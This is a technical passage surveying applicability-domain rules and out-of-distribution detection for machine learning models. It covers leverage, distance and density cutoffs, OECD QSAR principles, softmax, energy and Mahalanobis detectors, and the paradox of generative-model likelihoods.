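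Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the calculations but thinks they use the wrong space. Suppose the training data are two points on a circle, at 0 and 90 degrees. A new point at 45 degrees lies halfway between them along the circle, but it is outside their hull, the straight line segment joining them. If we describe the points by their angle instead, the hull is the interval from 0 to 90 degrees, and the new point is inside it. Similarly, the thousands of pixels in an image may depend on far fewer underlying quantities.

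He tested this on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose last hidden layer had 128 units. He trained an autoencoder to compress the 128 activities into a few numbers and reconstruct them, then fed the reconstructions back into the classifier. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and more accurate classifiers needed fewer. In this compressed space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

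The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which coordinates to use, and testing whether a point is in the hull can't resolve that. A safety check in the compressed space could also miss images unlike the training data. The autoencoder turns any image, even one of a shoe, into a point in that space, and the point may well land inside the hull. The experiments used ordinary test images, so they don't show how often this would happen.

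Bonnasse-Gahot also measured how close test images were to training images in the compressed space, which is more useful for checking inputs than whether they fall inside the hull. The closer a test image was to the training images, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and this pattern was stronger in more accurate networks. He saw no obvious relation between a network's accuracy and the share of test images inside the hull.

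### Functions that permit extrapolation

Extrapolation can also come with a guarantee if we know enough about the true relation. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang prove such guarantees in *Into the Danger Zone* (2026). In their setting, every input varies between −1 and 1 in the training data, and the learned function must work on a larger box in which each input varies between $-\omega$ and $\omega$, with $\omega > 1$. General-purpose bounds add a penalty for the difference between the training and test distributions, and the penalty remains however much training data there is. The new theorem has no such penalty. With $m$ noise-free examples, the worst error anywhere in the larger box shrinks at a rate of

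$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p}$$

for some $p$ between 0 and 1.

The price is a strong assumption about the true function. It must be holomorphic, which means that it extends smoothly to complex-valued inputs and has a power series around every point. Numbers $b_1, b_2, \dots$ limit how sharply it can change with each input, and a number $\varepsilon$ fixes how far the smooth extension must reach. The $b_i$ must fall off quickly enough from one input to the next, and together they must satisfy

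$$\big(\zeta^{2/p-1} - 1\big)\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon, \qquad \zeta = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}.$$

When $p = 1/2$, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$. Extending each range by 10% then requires the $b_i$ to add up to less than $0.36\varepsilon$. Extending it by 50% requires a sum below $0.06\varepsilon$, so the true function has to be about six times smoother. If the later inputs matter less and less, the theorem also covers boxes that extend further and further in those directions.

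This class includes many functions that map the parameters of a physical equation to its solution, but it excludes functions that return yes or no, because they jump between values. The theorem also requires the developer to fit a suitable family of polynomials or networks and find the member with the lowest training error, which ordinary network training isn't guaranteed to find. As with the law of falling bodies, the developer has to know from the physics that the true function stays smooth outside the original box.

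### Leverage

Without such knowledge, developers measure closeness. For linear regression there is a natural measure, the leverage that also appears in the shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation. If $X$ is the table of training inputs, with one row per example, the leverage of any input $x$ is

$$h(x) = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

The leverage $h(x)$ of an input $x$ is small near the centre of the training data and grows with distance from it, though more slowly in directions where the data vary a lot. If the true relation is linear and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error at a new input $x$ is $\sigma^2(1 + h(x))$.

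For example, someone fits a straight line to ten measurements at $x = 1, 2, \dots, 10$. The formula then becomes

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{10} + \frac{(x - 5.5)^2}{82.5}.$$

The expected squared error is $1.47\sigma^2$ at $x = 11$ and $3.65\sigma^2$ at $x = 20$.

Leave-one-out residuals provide a partial check on this. The measurement at $x = 10$ has a leverage of 0.345. When it is left out, it lies just beyond the other nine, and its leverage relative to them is $0.345/(1-0.345) = 0.53$, so its leave-one-out error should have a variance of $1.53\sigma^2$. If the leave-one-out errors of high-leverage examples are much larger than predicted, the relation is probably not linear at the edges. The prediction at $x = 20$ can't be checked this way because no measurement lies that far out, and its error variance of $3.65\sigma^2$ is correct only if the relation stays linear up to that point.

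Chemists often flag a compound if its leverage exceeds three times the average in the training data. With 20 features and 100 examples, the average is 0.2 and the cutoff is 0.6. Leverage measures distance from a single centre, so it works badly for data in several clusters, where the empty space between two clusters can have the lowest leverage.

### Neighbours and density

Measuring the distance to nearby training points avoids this problem. The developer can use the distance to the nearest training point, the distance to the fifth nearest, or the average distance to the nearest five. All three are large for an input in the gap between two clusters.

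These distances depend on the features' units. If one feature is income in pounds and another is age in years, income dominates unless the developer rescales both, typically to a standard deviation of 1. But after rescaling, an irrelevant feature counts as much as a decisive one. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper on network features computed from satellite data, keeps one set of features on its original scale because the size of each value is meaningful. Rescaling those features would change which of them dominate the distance.

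Nearest-neighbour distance also doesn't distinguish an input next to one stray training point from an input in the middle of a thousand. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bump of fixed width, the bandwidth, on every training point and adding up the bumps. The total at a new input is high where many training points are close together. If the bandwidth is too small, the density is zero almost everywhere except at the training points, and if it is too large, separate clusters merge.

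### How distances lose contrast

All these rules work less well as the number of features grows. The squared distance between two points is a sum of one term per feature. With $d$ independent features, the mean of this sum grows in proportion to $d$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so the distances vary less relative to their average.

When data have 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, each with standard deviation 1, the average distance between two points is about 45. Among 10,000 training points, the nearest to a typical new input is about 41 away and the farthest about 48, so the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the others.

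A large fault in one feature can also have little effect on the distance. Suppose one of the 1,000 features is ten standard deviations from its average because a sensor broke. This adds about 100 to a squared distance of about 2,000, so the average distance to the training points rises only from 44.7 to 45.8. A simple range check on that feature would have caught the fault.

Distance rules can still work on data with hundreds of columns because real features are usually correlated. If a thousand features depend on only ten underlying quantities, the data behave more like data in ten dimensions than in a thousand. Choosing and weighting the features matters more than the exact distance formula, but a developer who drops a feature as unimportant also stops checking whether new inputs have unusual values for it.

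### The requirement for chemical models

Chemical regulators have asked for applicability domains for over twenty years. They often lack animal or laboratory tests for a substance, so they consider predictions from quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs), which are models that relate a molecule's structure to its effects, such as toxicity to fish. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed that a QSAR in regulatory use should be accompanied by five pieces of information, including an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and "a defined domain of applicability" (OECD, 2004).

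The principle requires a domain but doesn't specify how to compute one. A developer could satisfy it with feature ranges, a leverage cutoff or a list of permitted chemical groups, so two models for the same property may have very different domains.

A valid model can still give an invalid result for a particular substance. The OECD (2023) therefore added principles for judging individual predictions. An assessor checks that the input is correct, that the substance is within the applicability domain, that the prediction is reliable and that the outcome suits its purpose. Reliability is a separate check from the applicability domain, so an assessor can't accept a prediction merely because the substance resembles the training data.

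### The area of applicability

The cutoff is the most arbitrary part of most rules. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, use cross-validation to set it. They define a map's *area of applicability* as the area for which, on average, the model's cross-validation error applies. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*, a 2026 study of forests in the Carpathian Mountains, follows their method in these steps:

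1. Rescale every feature to the same spread, then multiply it by its importance in the fitted model, so that features the model hardly uses count for little.
2. For each new location, find the distance to the nearest training point.
3. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
4. Compute the same index for every training point, but measure to the nearest training point in a different cross-validation fold.
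5. Find the quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of these training values. The cutoff is the largest training value that does not exceed $Q_3 + 1.5(Q_3 - Q_1)$, the usual limit for outliers in a box plot.
6. A new location is inside the area of applicability if its index is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the average distance between training points is 4, and the lower and upper quartiles of the training points' index values are 0.10 and 0.20. The limit is then $0.20 + 1.5 \times 0.10 = 0.35$. A location 1.2 away from its nearest training point has an index of $1.2 / 4 = 0.30$ and is inside if the largest training value below the limit is at least 0.30. A location 2 away has an index of $2 / 4 = 0.50$ and is outside.

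Step 4 links the area to the score by measuring how dissimilar the held-out points were from the data used to predict them. The developer then applies the cross-validated error only to locations that are no more dissimilar from the training data than the most dissimilar held-out point, excluding outliers.

The area therefore depends on the folds. If forest plots come in clusters, random folds usually leave each held-out plot with a near-identical neighbour in the training data, so the cutoff is low. Linnenbrink and colleagues found that random cross-validation gave a much smaller area than the other methods and a much better score, which held only inside that area. Spatial folds give a worse score for a larger area. Each score can be correct for its own area, but it is a mistake to quote the score from random folds for the whole map.

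The cutoff is still a convention borrowed from box plots. No step accounts for how large an error the user can tolerate, so the area of applicability differs from the reliable domain. An average should hold over the area as a whole, but the function may be badly wrong at particular locations inside it. Meyer and Pebesma's index also measures only the distance to the nearest training point. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, adds the *local point density*, the number of training points within the cutoff distance of a location. A location with forty such neighbours has better support than one with a single neighbour. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) notes that this count depends on the fitted model's feature weights, so it is hard to use as a common standard for different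 models.

How well the index predicts error varies. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates the trade passing through ports from satellite images, found only a weak relation. It repeatedly split about 70 US ports into random halves, fitted the model to one half and compared the index with the error on the other. Over 60 splits, the rank correlation averaged 0.25 and was positive in 56. At that average correlation, if two ports are compared, the one less similar to the training data has the larger error about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

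They then computed the index for 35 Russian ports that lacked trade statistics, and none was more dissimilar than the most dissimilar US port. This is mildly reassuring, but the index compares only the model's inputs. If the same number of ships in the images means a different amount of trade in Russia, every estimate can be wrong even though every port passes the check. All the rules in this section have this limitation, because none of them uses the correct answer for the new input.

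### A density cutoff based on held-out errors

Schultz and colleagues set the cutoff by looking at the errors themselves. Their method is for models that predict a quantity from a table of features, and their examples come from materials science. They first define a dissimilarity score. After rescaling the features, they estimate the density of the training data, using bumps that fall to exactly zero at the edge of the bandwidth. The score of a new input $x$ is

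$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{density at } x}{\text{highest density at any training point}}.$$

It is 0 at the most crowded training point and 1 wherever no training point is within the bandwidth.

They then find the cutoff as follows:

1. Run ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which supplies held-out points similar to the training data.
2. Sort the data into two or three clusters by their features, and hold out one cluster at a time. This supplies held-out points that are less similar. Resampling within each cluster produces many different versions of this split.
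3. For every held-out point, record the model's error and the score $d$, both computed without using that point for training.
4. Label each point "in domain" if the model's error is below a limit and "out of domain" otherwise. The limit is the typical error of a trivial model that always predicts the average of the training data.
5. Choose the cutoff on $d$ that best reproduces these labels.

Another version sorts the held-out points by $d$ into ten bins and labels each bin by its overall error. This reduces the effect of chance, because a model can make a small error on an unfamiliar input by luck. Once the cutoff is fixed, checking a new input requires only its features.

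Each cutoff was judged by its precision, the share of accepted points that are in domain, and its recall, the share of in-domain points that the rule accepts. The cutoff with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was chosen. The results below are for random forests, with labels for individual points.

| Data | In domain, among all held-out points | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
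| Movement of impurity atoms in metals | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Artificial test function | 73% | 93% | 86% |
| Embrittlement of irradiated steel | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Strength of steel alloys | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |

The method clearly works on the first two data sets. On the other three, precision equals the share of in-domain points and recall is 100%, so the chosen rule accepted essentially everything. The F1 scores there are between 0.77 and 0.85, the same as for a rule that never flags anything. This happened in seven of the 20 combinations of data set and model type. The density score carried some information in all 20, so the problem is partly due to choosing the cutoff by F1. Schultz and colleagues mention that one could instead require a minimum precision, which would reject more good predictions.

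With labels for bins, 16 of the 20 combinations reached a perfect F1 score. This is limited evidence, because there are only ten bins to separate and the researchers chose the cutoff on those same bins, which they acknowledge can overfit.

They also checked whether the score agrees with chemical knowledge. When trained on steels, the score separated copper and aluminium alloys from ordinary steels almost perfectly. It did less well for impurity atoms in metals, where they counted alkaline earth, transition and post-transition metals as in domain. When the cutoff was strict enough that 95% of the accepted materials were chemically suitable, only 20% of the suitable materials were accepted.

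Performance also depends on the error limit, and doing better than a constant guess is a low standard. When Schultz and colleagues lowered the limit to a quarter of its original value on the artificial function, the rule still had a precision of 97% and a recall of 73%. At a hundredth, precision fell to 19%. Density can distinguish inputs where the model is useful from those where it is useless, but it can't identify those where the model is extremely accurate.

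The paper lists four ways in which the method can break down:

- The model can't learn the relation at all. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes, every bin was out of domain and no cutoff existed.
- The model's own uncertainty estimates are poor. This affects a version of the method that labels bins by the quality of those estimates instead of by the size of the errors.
- The data don't form distinct clusters. The held-out clusters then resemble the training data, so there are too few out-of-domain examples from which to set a cutoff.
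- There are too many features for a good density estimate. F1 was about 0.09 lower with larger feature sets, of up to 1,000, than with 25 or 50. The researchers recommend 50 or fewer, though they never saw the method fail completely for this reason.

The third case limits what any such procedure can do. The developer can set the cutoff using only the kinds of unfamiliar input that held-out parts of the data can imitate. If the data contain only steels, the held-out clusters are also steels, and their errors don't measure how the model would perform on polymers. The method has also not been tested on images or text, which have thousands of raw features.

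### How the rules compare

*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) compares several rules on five public data sets, including house prices and wine quality, with seven types of regression model. The vaccine maker GSK sponsored the work because it wanted to know when to trust a model that predicts the vaccine yield of a batch.

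They ranked the test inputs from most to least trustworthy according to each rule and accepted them in that order until the average error passed a limit. The share accepted is the rule's coverage, so higher coverage means the rule put more of the accurate predictions first.

| Rule | Average coverage (share of test inputs accepted) |
|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 62% |
| Leverage | 48% |
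| Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 46% |
| Average distance to the five nearest | 46% |
| Distance to the nearest training point | 25% |
| Angle to the five nearest, ignoring distance | 23% |

The best rule trains an ensemble of several copies of the model on resampled data and measures how much their predictions differ, rather than how close the input is to the training data. This reflects what the model does with the input, whereas a distance is the same for every model trained on the same features. The ensemble was not always better, since on Californian house prices it covered 48% and leverage covered 68%.

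Using only the nearest training point did much worse than using the fifth-nearest, probably because a single neighbour can be close by accident. This may be a weakness of the dissimilarity index, although the benchmark did not weight features by importance as Meyer and Pebesma do.

The test inputs were a random 30% of each data set, so the comparison shows how well each rule ranks ordinary inputs. It doesn't show which rule would flag a kind of house or wine absent from the data. The ensemble may not keep its lead on such inputs, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. A distance rule would at least flag the input as unusual, provided that it is unusual in a feature the rule measures.

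## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's internal features

Distance rules on raw features suit tables better than images or text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. But a neural network computes its own features while producing an answer, and developers can use those to check an input. *Out-of-distribution detection* means scoring inputs by how unlike the training data they appear and flagging those that score high. We call inputs from the distribution $P$ that supplied the training data *familiar*, and inputs from any other distribution *foreign*.

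### Building a detector

Most detectors are additions to a classifier that somebody has already trained:

1. Choose a score $s(x)$ that tends to be higher for foreign inputs.
2. Compute it for familiar inputs held out from training.
3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these scores, often the 95th. With 2,000 held-out images, that is the 1,900th score in ascending order.
4. Flag every new input that scores above the threshold.

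Such a detector flags about 5% of future familiar inputs whatever score it uses, even a random number. The share of foreign inputs it catches depends on the score and on which foreign inputs turn up, and this share cannot be estimated from the familiar data.

### Softmax and energy

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

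$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the largest of these values, $\max_k p_k$, to detect both errors and foreign inputs. The detector flags an input when this value is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the value alone is a misleading measure of confidence, so the detector relies only on foreign inputs tending to get lower values than familiar ones.

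The largest softmax probability responds to how far the top class is ahead of the others. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. The *energy score* does respond to such a change:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}.$$

Here a high value leads to a flag. With logits of 10, 0 and 0, the largest softmax probability is 0.9999 and the energy is −10. With logits of 5, −5 and −5, the softmax value is the same but the energy is −5. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real case, in which a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had softmax values of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The two scores are related by

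$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k + E(x).$$

For familiar inputs, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so adding them cancels some of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a detector uses.

Energy has a weakness too, according to *TriScore* (2026), because some classes get systematically larger logits than others, even when the evidence for a particular input is no stronger. A strange image that resembles such a class can then have energy as low as that of an ordinary image of another class. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy.

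### Mahalanobis distance

Both scores use only the final logits. The layer before them usually has hundreds of features, which we can write as a vector $h(x)$. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of the training examples in class $c$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features around their class averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$M(x) = \min_c\, \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

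The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts the features on a common scale. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 within a class, a deviation of 5 units from the class average adds 25 to $M$ for the first and 0.25 for the second. The formula resembles leverage but has a centre for every class, so an input in the empty space between two classes gets a high score.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes this distance at several layers of the network and combines the results with logistic regression. The distance depends only on features that the network has learned to compute, so it can miss a strange input if nothing in training rewarded the network for detecting what makes that input strange.

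### Results on near and far images

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, sorts unfamiliar images into *near* ones, which are closer in meaning or appearance to the familiar classes, and *far* ones, which are substantially different (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, the near images include those of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, and the far images include MNIST digits.

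The table gives the share of foreign images that detectors miss when they accept 95% of familiar ones. The first two rows come from *AOE* (2026), and each is an average over several sets of foreign images. The next two come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose detector uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The last two come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

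| Familiar images | Detector | Near images missed | Far images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Largest softmax probability | 48% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest softmax probability | 55% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP-based | 37% (CIFAR-100) | 0.00% (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP-based | 60% (CIFAR-10) | 0.01% (MNIST) |
| ImageNet | Largest softmax probability | 81% (SSB-Hard), 61% (NINCO) | 37% (iNaturalist), 61% (Textures) |
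| ImageNet | Vendi novelty score | 70% (SSB-Hard), 42% (NINCO) | 15% (iNaturalist), 43% (Textures) |

The CLIP-based detector flags practically every handwritten digit as unfamiliar but misses more than half of the CIFAR-10 images when CIFAR-100 is the familiar dataset. Testing it only on digits would therefore give a misleading picture of how well it works. Even the best detectors in the table miss a large share of unfamiliar images that are close to the familiar classes.

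The labels "near" and "far" are a rough guide, though. On CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline does slightly worse on the far images. For ImageNet, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators assigned image sets to the two groups by how hard they were to detect, so the gap there is partly a result of that sorting.

A method's rank also depends on the network and the data. On the ImageNet network used for the last two rows, the published method ASH had an average AUC of 45%, slightly worse than guessing. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on photographs, and searches for new settings on each benchmark. The search uses sample foreign images where the benchmark provides them, but a hospital or factory may have none.

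### How often an alarm is right

Even a detector that catches most foreign inputs can produce mostly false alarms if foreign inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are foreign, and a detector catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs:

- 100 are foreign, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. If the detector caught only 30% of the foreign inputs, as the Vendi score does on SSB-Hard, about 6% of the alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right while catching 90% of foreign inputs, the detector could flag at most 0.9% of familiar inputs.

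The detector may still be worth having even though only 15% of its alarms are correct. Only ten of the 9,415 inputs it accepts are foreign, which reduces the share of foreign inputs the network handles from 1% to about 0.1%. Whether this justifies 495 false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A second look by a radiologist takes a few minutes, while an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway may cause a crash.

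A developer can measure the 5% on held-out familiar data but usually has to guess the 90%. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that nobody has a representative sample of everything outside a system's intended use, so tests on chosen sets of unfamiliar inputs can compare detectors but can't give an absolute detection rate. The detection rate is easier to quantify for a check on a known cause of out-of-scope use. If half of all out-of-scope uses of a driving component occur because the vehicle has left Germany, and a location check catches 99% of these, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses.

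### Density models and their failure

The most direct approach would be to estimate the density $p(x)$ of the familiar inputs and flag any input with low density. Generative models seem suited to this, because training makes them assign high density, or *likelihood*, to the training images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the idea with Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow. A flow uses an invertible network $g$ to map each image to a point in a space of the same dimension, where the points should follow a simple distribution $p_Z$ such as a Gaussian. The density of an image is then

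$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the last term accounts for how much $g$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, for which a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |
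| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new CIFAR-10 pictures. The difference in log-likelihood averaged about 3,300 bits per image, and each image has 3,072 dimensions. The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood than house numbers.

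### Explanations for the high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, which was higher for house numbers. They retrained Glow with a constant stretching term, and the effect remained. For this restricted model, they used the averages and variances of the pixels to approximate the gap in expected log-likelihood between house numbers and CIFAR-10:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,a_1^2 + 6.5\,a_2^2 + 14.5\,a_3^2\right).$$

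Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian, and $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ depend on the network's parameters. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which the CIFAR-10 variance exceeds the house-number variance in each colour channel. Since all the terms are squares with positive weights, the expression can't be negative, whatever parameter values training produces. The two image sets have similar averages, but the house-number images vary less, so they lie closer to the centre, where the density is high. As expected, moving pixels towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both image sets.

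In high dimensions, the point of highest density can also be unlike anything the model would generate. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about $e^{1536}$ times as high as at those samples, but the region around the centre is so small that samples almost never fall there. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore uses the *typical set*, which for single inputs consists of those with

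$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where the entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution. A test based on this set flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the reasoning is hard to extend beyond simple distributions like this Gaussian.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, emphasise the entropy of the incoming data instead. If inputs come from $Q$, their average log-likelihood under the model is

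$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) - H(Q).$$

The first term penalises a mismatch between $Q$ and the model, as a detector should, but the second favours simple data with low entropy and can outweigh the first. Dividing by the likelihood from a second, more general model removes $H(Q)$ on average, which may explain why detectors based on such ratios work better. Entropy can't be the whole explanation, however, because a perfect density model would give every house number a density of zero if house numbers and CIFAR-10 images don't overlap. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that imperfect models may be part of the problem.

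Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show how a small error in a model can have this effect. Suppose a model puts 99.99% of its probability on a thin sheet in three-dimensional space and, by mistake, 0.01% on a thin line far away. If both are a million times as long as they are thick, the line has so little volume that its density is 100 times the sheet's, even though only one sample in 10,000 comes from it. Simple images tend to vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so a model can likewise give them high density but rarely generate them.

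Kamkari and colleagues estimate how many directions of variation the model has around an input. They accept the input only if both this number and the likelihood are high. They report that their method matches or beats other detectors using the same generative models.

### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect density model would not be enough to detect foreign inputs. The probability that an input is foreign depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{foreign})/p(x)$, and knowing the denominator doesn't determine the ratio. If familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and foreign ones around 2 with the same variance, the best score is $x$, since larger values are more likely to be foreign. An accurate density model of familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same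 density, although 2 is far more likely to be foreign.

They mainly criticise scores taken from classifiers. A classifier learns whatever features separate its classes, so a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has one of those features. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

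Softmax and energy scores can also mistake ambiguous inputs for foreign ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network often has low confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with foreign ones, the AUC was about 0.6. Networks also often classified foreign images with high confidence. Across 14 networks, scores based on the logits missed more than 60% of foreign images on average at the usual 95% threshold.

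To estimate how much better a detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. Its error (one minus the AUC) was over 5% on a difficult foreign set, even with features from a very large network trained on internet images. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate more of the images. Choosing the most useful combinations of features raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten points on average, but the best choice for one foreign set made detection worse on others.

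They also doubt that ensemble disagreement solves the problem, because the disagreement should vanish as the training data grow, while foreign inputs still exist. This argument is convincing for models that converge to a single function given enough data, but less so for underspecified networks. For example, D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 still disagreed on many foreign images despite their large training set.

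Another remedy is to give the network sample foreign images in training. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal energy detector trained this way is equivalent to a classifier that separates familiar inputs from the sample foreign ones. This answers the objection for foreign inputs like the samples, but Li and colleagues' tests are discouraging for others. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "foreign" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but often failed to recognise hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines, as foreign.

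Training on foreign samples can also make the classifier itself worse. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a set of foreign images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar classes fell by over ten points.

### When detection can't be learned

In some cases, no amount of familiar data is enough to learn a good detector. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If all foreign inputs fall between 0.5 and 0.6, the best detector may flag everything in that interval, even though this also flags 10% of familiar inputs. If they all fall between 0.9 and 1, it should flag the interval from 0.9 to 1 instead. The training data are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only those data can return the best detector in both.

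Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study in general when a learning procedure, given enough data, can get close to the best available detector with high probability. They derive a necessary condition for this and prove that detection can't be learned in several settings. They argue that the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in some practical cases, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in those cases.

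Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic. Several negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. For example, suppose the foreign inputs lie in a gap somewhere among the familiar ones. A developer can find any gap with enough training data, because the familiar examples eventually lie much closer together than the gap is wide. But no fixed number of examples is enough for every gap, however narrow, so a developer who doesn't know the gap's width can't tell whether they have enough data.

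### Errors as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, think that developers should try to detect the model's errors rather than foreign inputs. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. This is the reliable domain of $f$ with no tolerance for error, so it can change when the developer retrains the model. Being foreign, by contrast, depends only on the data, and its definition can be vague. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. Nothing in the data determines the step at which the images become foreign. If a detector flagged them all at the first step, four out of five of the predictions it rejected would have been correct.

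They simulated a perfect detector, which flags every foreign input and no familiar ones, with two types of network and 27 foreign sets. Nine sets contained classes the networks didn't know, so every prediction on them was wrong. In most of the tests with these nine sets, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of all errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the foreign images were altered or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones.

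The figure of 7% depends heavily on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar inputs, and 1% of all inputs belong to unknown classes. Out of 10,000 inputs, the classifier makes 100 errors on foreign inputs and about 624 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of foreign inputs would catch only 14% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also found that the best detector of foreign inputs was not always the best detector of errors. They recommend leaving misclassified training examples out of the data that define "normal". With this change, a simple detector based on feature ranges caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed almost the same.

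Their target is closer to what users need, and others have adopted it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study thresholds, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to camera-based systems that help aircraft land. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related check, which discards a prediction if the network's internal features lack the content its output normally relies on.

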